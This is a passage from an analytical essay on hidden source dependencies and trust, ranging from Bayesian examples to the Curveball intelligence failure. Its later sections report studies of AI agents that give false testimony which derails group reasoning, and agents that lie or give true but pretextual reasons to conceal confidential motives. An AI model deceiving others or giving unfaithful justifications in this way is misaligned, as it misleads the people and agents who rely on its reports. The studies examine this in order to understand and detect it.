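Two claims can rest on entirely separate documents and still share an error. Bara's examples include datasets that sample the same population and sensors exposed to the same environmental noise. In the first group of analysts, the accounts, the bank data and the interviews look separate, but suppliers may be nervous only because they have heard about the rating report. Cho and Gupta make the same point about provenance networks. A recorded connection is a reason to suspect dependence, but claims without one may still be dependent.

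AI agents also draw on what their models learned in training, so Bara argues that a record should cover all the information an agent could use, not just the documents it retrieved. Cho and Gupta describe a model that writes a procedure for an agent, works out what the procedure is supposed to do, invents test cases and judges the results. If the model gets the goal wrong at the start, all of its favourable judgements may repeat that error.

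This is a problem for He and Yu's rule. If the record leaves out the model, two agents running on the same model can count as independent, even though they may misread separate memos in the same way. If the record lists the model as an original source, those agents can never count as independent, whatever evidence each has found. Including the training data would also make agents from different companies count as dependent, since their models learned from much of the same text. Checking only whether sources overlap can't resolve this, so the client needs to estimate how strongly the agents' errors are correlated by testing them on questions with known answers.

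### Why speakers hide their sources

When listeners give extra weight to independent claims, speakers gain by appearing independent. In the earlier example of two analysts, a copied forecast should add nothing to the client's confidence, but it adds 14.5 percentage points if she believes it is independent. An analyst who copies a forecast therefore has a reason not to list the original as a source if they want to persuade the client or she is paying them for new evidence.

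Some schemes pay people more when their reports match those of others, on the theory that informed people will tend to agree. Bara points out that copying also produces matches, so these schemes can end up rewarding copying.

Checking signatures doesn't remove the incentive. As He and Yu note, a signature can establish who wrote a message, but not that the author is honest, accurate or independent of other sources. A group of speakers could invent several original documents and sign them all. Bara thinks the only defence against this is to restrict who can create an original source, for example by requiring certified hardware or a recognised institution. An analyst would find it hard to fake a bank's signature on payment data, but easy to make up an interview with an unnamed supplier.

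Some speakers have good reasons to keep their sources secret. For example, a journalist may want to show that two reports come from different people without naming either of them. Bara suggests that cryptography could help. Each speaker would commit to a list of sources that others can't read and the speaker can't change later. The speakers would then prove that their lists have no sources in common, without revealing the lists. But the proof would not cover any source that a speaker left off the list.

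Bara leaves open how to design a system in which nobody gains by misreporting where a claim came from. Someone who runs the agents has an easier problem, because she can log every document they open instead of asking them. A client who buys forecasts from outside analysts has no such log. If an analyst leaves the rating report off her list, no signature can show that she never read it.

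## What a discovered dependency should do to trust in the speaker

Suppose an analyst tells her client that a firm will miss an interest payment, lose its main supplier and have to sell its headquarters. Each claim is true exactly when its premise is true, and each premise is 90% likely to be true. If the three premises are independent, the chance that all three claims are false is 1 in 1,000. If the claims all depend on the same debt figure from the credit-rating report, that chance is 1 in 10.

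The average number of failures is 0.3 in both cases, so the analyst's long-run accuracy is 90%. Sharing a premise can even make her record look better. If she makes three such claims about each of ten firms, the chance that all thirty are right is 0.9³⁰, or 4%, with separate premises and 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, with one premise per firm. If all three claims about a firm fail, the odds that they share a premise rise 100-fold, but by then the client has acted on the claims.

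The effect of the overlap depends on how many of the three claims the client needs to be true. If selling her shares is right as long as any one of them holds, the shared premise lowers her chance of being right from 99.9% to 90%. If she needs all three to hold, the shared premise raises that chance from 73% to 90%.

### Discounting the claims and discounting the speaker

A client who discovers that the analyst's three claims rest on the same debt figure should reassess how strongly they support her decision. She can do this without judging the analyst's character, and her answer would be the same if the analyst had mentioned the shared figure in a footnote she missed. Whether to trust the analyst less is a separate question, and the answer affects how much she should rely on everything else the analyst has told her.

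Suppose the client is 90% sure that the analyst is candid, meaning that she discloses the dependencies she knows about. An undisclosed dependency turns up in 5% of reports by candid speakers and 50% of reports by concealing ones. By Bayes' rule,

P(candid | dependency found) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.045 / 0.095 ≈ 0.47

After one discovery, the client's confidence falls from 90% to just under 50%. The chance that the analyst's next report has an undisclosed dependency also rises, from 9.5% to 29%.

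The 5% figure assumes that candid speakers usually know what they relied on, but people often don't, as Maier's experiment with the cords showed. Suppose instead that 30% of candid speakers' reports have an undisclosed dependency. Concealing speakers have blind spots too, and if these add an undisclosed dependency to 30% of their otherwise clean reports, their rate rises from 50% to 65%. With these rates, the client's confidence in the analyst's candour falls only to 81%.

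That reflects better on the analyst but is no more reassuring for the client. At these rates, the chance that any given report from this analyst contains an undisclosed dependency was already 34% before the client found one, and it is now 37%. The client has learned little about the analyst's honesty, but she should have been checking for shared sources all along.

A hidden dependency should also lower trust more when the speaker is unlikely to have overlooked it. An analyst might not notice that a rating report had made her read the accounts pessimistically, but she could hardly forget copying her forecast from it. Suppose we are 90% confident that she is candid, and that undisclosed copying occurs in 1% of candid speakers' reports and 50% of concealing speakers' reports. Finding it in her report should then reduce our confidence to about 15%.

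### A hundred reports from one man

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. A US commission on intelligence about Iraq's weapons concluded in 2005 that they had based this judgement largely on the claims of one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who said Iraq was producing biological agents in mobile facilities. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him.

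The October estimate attributed the claim about mobile facilities to "multiple sensitive sources", which was literally true, since three other people had supplied one report each. But the DIA had issued a notice in May 2002 that one of the three was a fabricator, and another took back his account in 2003. The error also spread to other judgements. An analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* (2005) said that much of the confidence about Iraq's chemical weapons was based on confidence about its biological weapons.

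Several people had doubts about Curveball before the war. Germany's intelligence service controlled access to him, and according to the National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington, it refused to certify his information or hand over transcripts of his interviews. In autumn 2002, one of its representatives told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief thought this was "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence. The CIA's head of operations also knew that Curveball was hard to handle, but he told the commission he didn't recall knowing how much depended on Curveball.

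So some of the people who knew about the doubts didn't know about the dependency. An assistant to the CIA's deputy director knew about both. In December 2002 he called a meeting at which an operations officer argued against relying on Curveball and a weapons analyst defended him. In his written summary, the assistant played down the doubts. In February 2003, the Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented Curveball's claims to the United Nations. The commission found no evidence that CIA leaders had warned Powell, although officials later gave conflicting accounts of who had told whom.

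After the war, inspectors found no evidence of mobile weapons facilities. Travel records showed that Curveball had been abroad when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at one of them, and the CIA withdrew his reports in 2004.

Curveball's word deserved almost no further trust. The weapons analysts are a harder case because they seem to have believed him. Satellite images showed a wall across a route he said the trailers used, and the analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary structure to deceive them. They failed more in judgement than in candour, so a policymaker had reason to check their other conclusions but not to suspect them of lying.

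Afterwards, the DIA began attaching its fabrication notices to the original reports, and by late 2007 the heads of several agencies had to formally assess the sources behind major estimates. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, also issued rules on sourcing in 2007. The 2015 version, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, tells analysts to cite the most original usable source. It also "strongly" encourages, but does not require, a summary of which sources matter most to the main judgements and which of them meaningfully corroborate one another. From such a summary in 2002, Powell would have learned that nearly all the evidence for mobile facilities came from one man. But the summary's value depends on analysts knowing which sources are really separate.

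### False evidence after the deceiver has left

Distrusting a source doesn't remove its claims from circulation. The DIA's May 2002 notice didn't withdraw the fabricator's report, so analysts had to remember that it was unreliable. By July his information was appearing in intelligence papers again, and it later reached Powell's speech.

Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, found something similar in groups of AI agents. They wrote 120 stories in which people move an object from one container to another. Five agents each knew about only some of the moves, but together they knew enough to work out where the object ended up. In a second version of each story, one of the two agents that knew about the last move gave false testimony about it. Across groups running GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, the share of runs in which most of the other four agents found the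 truth fell from 72.5% to 14.2%.

The researchers then used GPT-5.5 for all the agents and had the fifth agent leave before the discussion began. A majority of the other four found the truth in 93 of the 120 stories when the fifth agent had given no relevant testimony, but in only 37 when it had given false testimony. In the last round of discussion, 273 honest agents still cited the false testimony, and 197 of them accepted its answer.

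The lie was often hard to expose because it didn't contradict the other witness. In the most damaging version, the deceiver invented an extra move after the real last one, so the honest witness's account seemed accurate but out of date. Yan and colleagues also traced each agent's statements back to the testimony they came from while the deceiver was still present. Of the agents that used only the true testimony in the first round, 83% had picked up the false testimony by the second. Only 38% of those that started with the false testimony picked up the true one.

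Nobody told the remaining agents that the testimony was false, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have kept using it after a warning. The models also ran with little or no reasoning before each answer. But a warning about the deceiver would not have been enough to remove the testimony's influence, because by the later rounds many statements repeated it at second or third hand. The agents would also have needed a record of which statements derived from it, like the labels in de Kleer's truth maintenance system.

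General suspicion was a poor substitute. Yan and colleagues added three observers that had no evidence of their own and rarely accepted either testimony. With these observers in the discussion, the group settled on the false answer 90% less often but didn't find the truth more often. In most cases where it would have been wrong, it stayed uncertain instead, which is better if acting on a wrong answer is worse than not acting.

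### When agents suspect one another

The candour calculation treats speakers as either candid or concealing, but the same speaker may be candid about some things and not others. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) studied AI agents that had an understandable reason to conceal something. In a simulated company, personal agents represented four employees and had to divide two tasks among the employees. Alice and Carol had refused in private messages to work with Bob because he had harassed them, but one of them had to join him. Their agents could read these messages and had instructions to keep them confidential, while another agent kept asking for reasons.

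Of the 140 agents representing Alice or Carol in the main experiment with open-weight models, 135 tried to avoid Bob. Forty-one of these made false claims, such as saying that Alice was well prepared for the other task when she had written that she wasn't. Another 66 cited something true as if it were their actual reason. Those 66 agents' justifications were unfaithful, as this report uses the term, even though each statement in them was true.

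Taraz and colleagues tested one such excuse by removing Alice's motive for avoiding Bob. Her agent could accept a colleague's request for a 4 p.m. meeting, which clashed with the first meeting about Bob's task. When Alice had the motive, her agent cited the clash as a reason for refusing the task in 28 of 70 runs. When she didn't, it declined the colleague's request or asked him to choose another time in 58 of 62 runs, so the clash, though real, wasn't what made the agents refuse the task.

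The researchers also recorded when agents suspected one another of being untruthful. A language model read each agent's reasoning, private notes and public messages from 82 runs with a stricter confidentiality instruction. It found 187 doubts in 60 of the runs, about half of them firm conclusions and half suspicions. The agents expressed 62% of these doubts publicly and reported 18% only to the employee they represented. The other 20% had no visible effect.

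About half of the doubts (95) concerned what someone had said or agreed earlier, which other agents could check against the record. Only 27 concerned pretexts, although pretexts had been the most common kind of deception in the main experiment. Agents often became suspicious when a stated reason was easy to work around. In one run, Carol's agent pointed out that Alice's scheduling problem couldn't explain why she refused the task, since she was free at other times, and asked her to switch. Yudkowsky's question about a "true rejection" is the same test.

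These figures measure how often agents became suspicious. The language model that recorded the doubts didn't judge whether they were correct. An observer who reads only the public messages would miss more than a third of the doubts. An agent that keeps a doubt to itself also gives its peers one less reason to check a claim.

The agents' candour also depended on their instructions. With no instruction about confidentiality, 71% of agents revealed that their employee wanted to avoid Bob, and 38% didn't deceive anyone. With the strongest instruction, only 1% revealed it and 21% didn't deceive anyone. The models were the same, so a peer that caught an agent giving a pretext would have learned more about the agent's situation than about its general honesty. The peer would have good reason to doubt what the agent said about the choice of task, but much less reason to doubt its account of something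 like last month's sales.

### Whether disclosure protects trust

If finding a hidden dependency greatly reduces a listener's trust in the speaker, disclosing it in advance seems like the obvious solution. Listeners can then allow for what might have distorted a claim, and speakers have less to fear from exposure. Marchal and colleagues argue that trust in AI agents should rest partly on systems that record where the agents' claims come from.

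But disclosure can lower trust. In thirteen experiments, *The transparency dilemma* found that people who disclosed using AI in their work were trusted less than people who didn't, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* adds that gentler wording, such as saying a person had reviewed the AI's output, didn't prevent the drop. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI.

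A speaker who cares only about being trusted therefore has to weigh a certain small loss against a possible larger one. Suppose, for illustration, that disclosing a dependency lowers trust by 10 points and being caught hiding it lowers trust by 20. Concealment then loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below half. So when listeners rarely check, the larger penalty for exposure isn't enough to make disclosure worthwhile. This adds to the incentive speakers already have to make their claims look independent.

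The amount of detail may matter too. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested labels on news articles written with AI and found that detailed disclosures reduced readers' trust, but some others did not. Yet about two thirds of participants preferred the detailed version. Readers may reasonably want information that makes them trust an article less.

Disclosure can succeed by lowering trust if listeners were too trusting before. A client who learns that one of two agreeing analysts copied the other should become less confident in their forecast. Disclosure works if she then counts the pair as one analyst, but not if she still counts them as two or dismisses both. Studies that measure only whether trust went up or down can't distinguish these cases.

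Disclosure can also change what speakers say. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied advisers with conflicts of interest, such as earning more when the person they advised overestimated a value. People who knew about the conflict discounted the advice too little, and advisers could give more biased advice after disclosing it. Some advisers might feel that a warned listener can protect himself, and others might exaggerate to make up for the discount they expected. If an adviser inflates an estimate by £10 million without disclosure but by £20 million with it, and the listener subtracts only £5 million because of the disclosure, he ends up £15 million too high instead of £10 million.

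The warning may not even reduce the listener's reliance on the advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation, suggests that a patient might trust a doctor more after hearing that a drug's manufacturer funds the doctor's research, because the doctor seems open or expert. Patients may also follow advice they distrust so that they don't seem to accuse the doctor of bias. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reports that this pressure weakens when people can turn the advice down privately.

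Cain and Banker review other studies in which disclosure did reduce bias, when listeners received feedback, could punish bad advice or dealt with advisers who had strong professional norms. They object that these studies made it unrealistically easy to tell that an adviser was lying. In one, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and many gave figures outside it. A doctor who recommends a drug made by a company that pays her may sincerely think it is the best choice, and one patient's recovery won't show whether she was biased. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, found that compulsory disclosure can make bias worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

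The objection applies less to shared sources than to conflicts of interest. A patient who learns that a company pays her doctor still has to guess how much this affected the doctor's advice, but if a client learns that two forecasts came from the same rating report, he can count them as one or look for a forecast that didn't use the report. Clear information isn't always enough, though. Enke and Zimmermann's participants still overcounted when they knew about an overlap, and Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected.

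A client can still encourage disclosure by treating a declared overlap differently from one she discovers. She should discount the claims equally in both cases, but a declaration can be evidence of candour. Suppose candid analysts volunteer a shared source in 40% of their reports and concealing ones do so in 10%. A client who was 90% sure that an analyst was candid should be 97% sure after the analyst volunteers a shared source. If she instead trusts the analyst less for declaring the overlap, she gives her other analysts a reason to leave the rating report off their lists.
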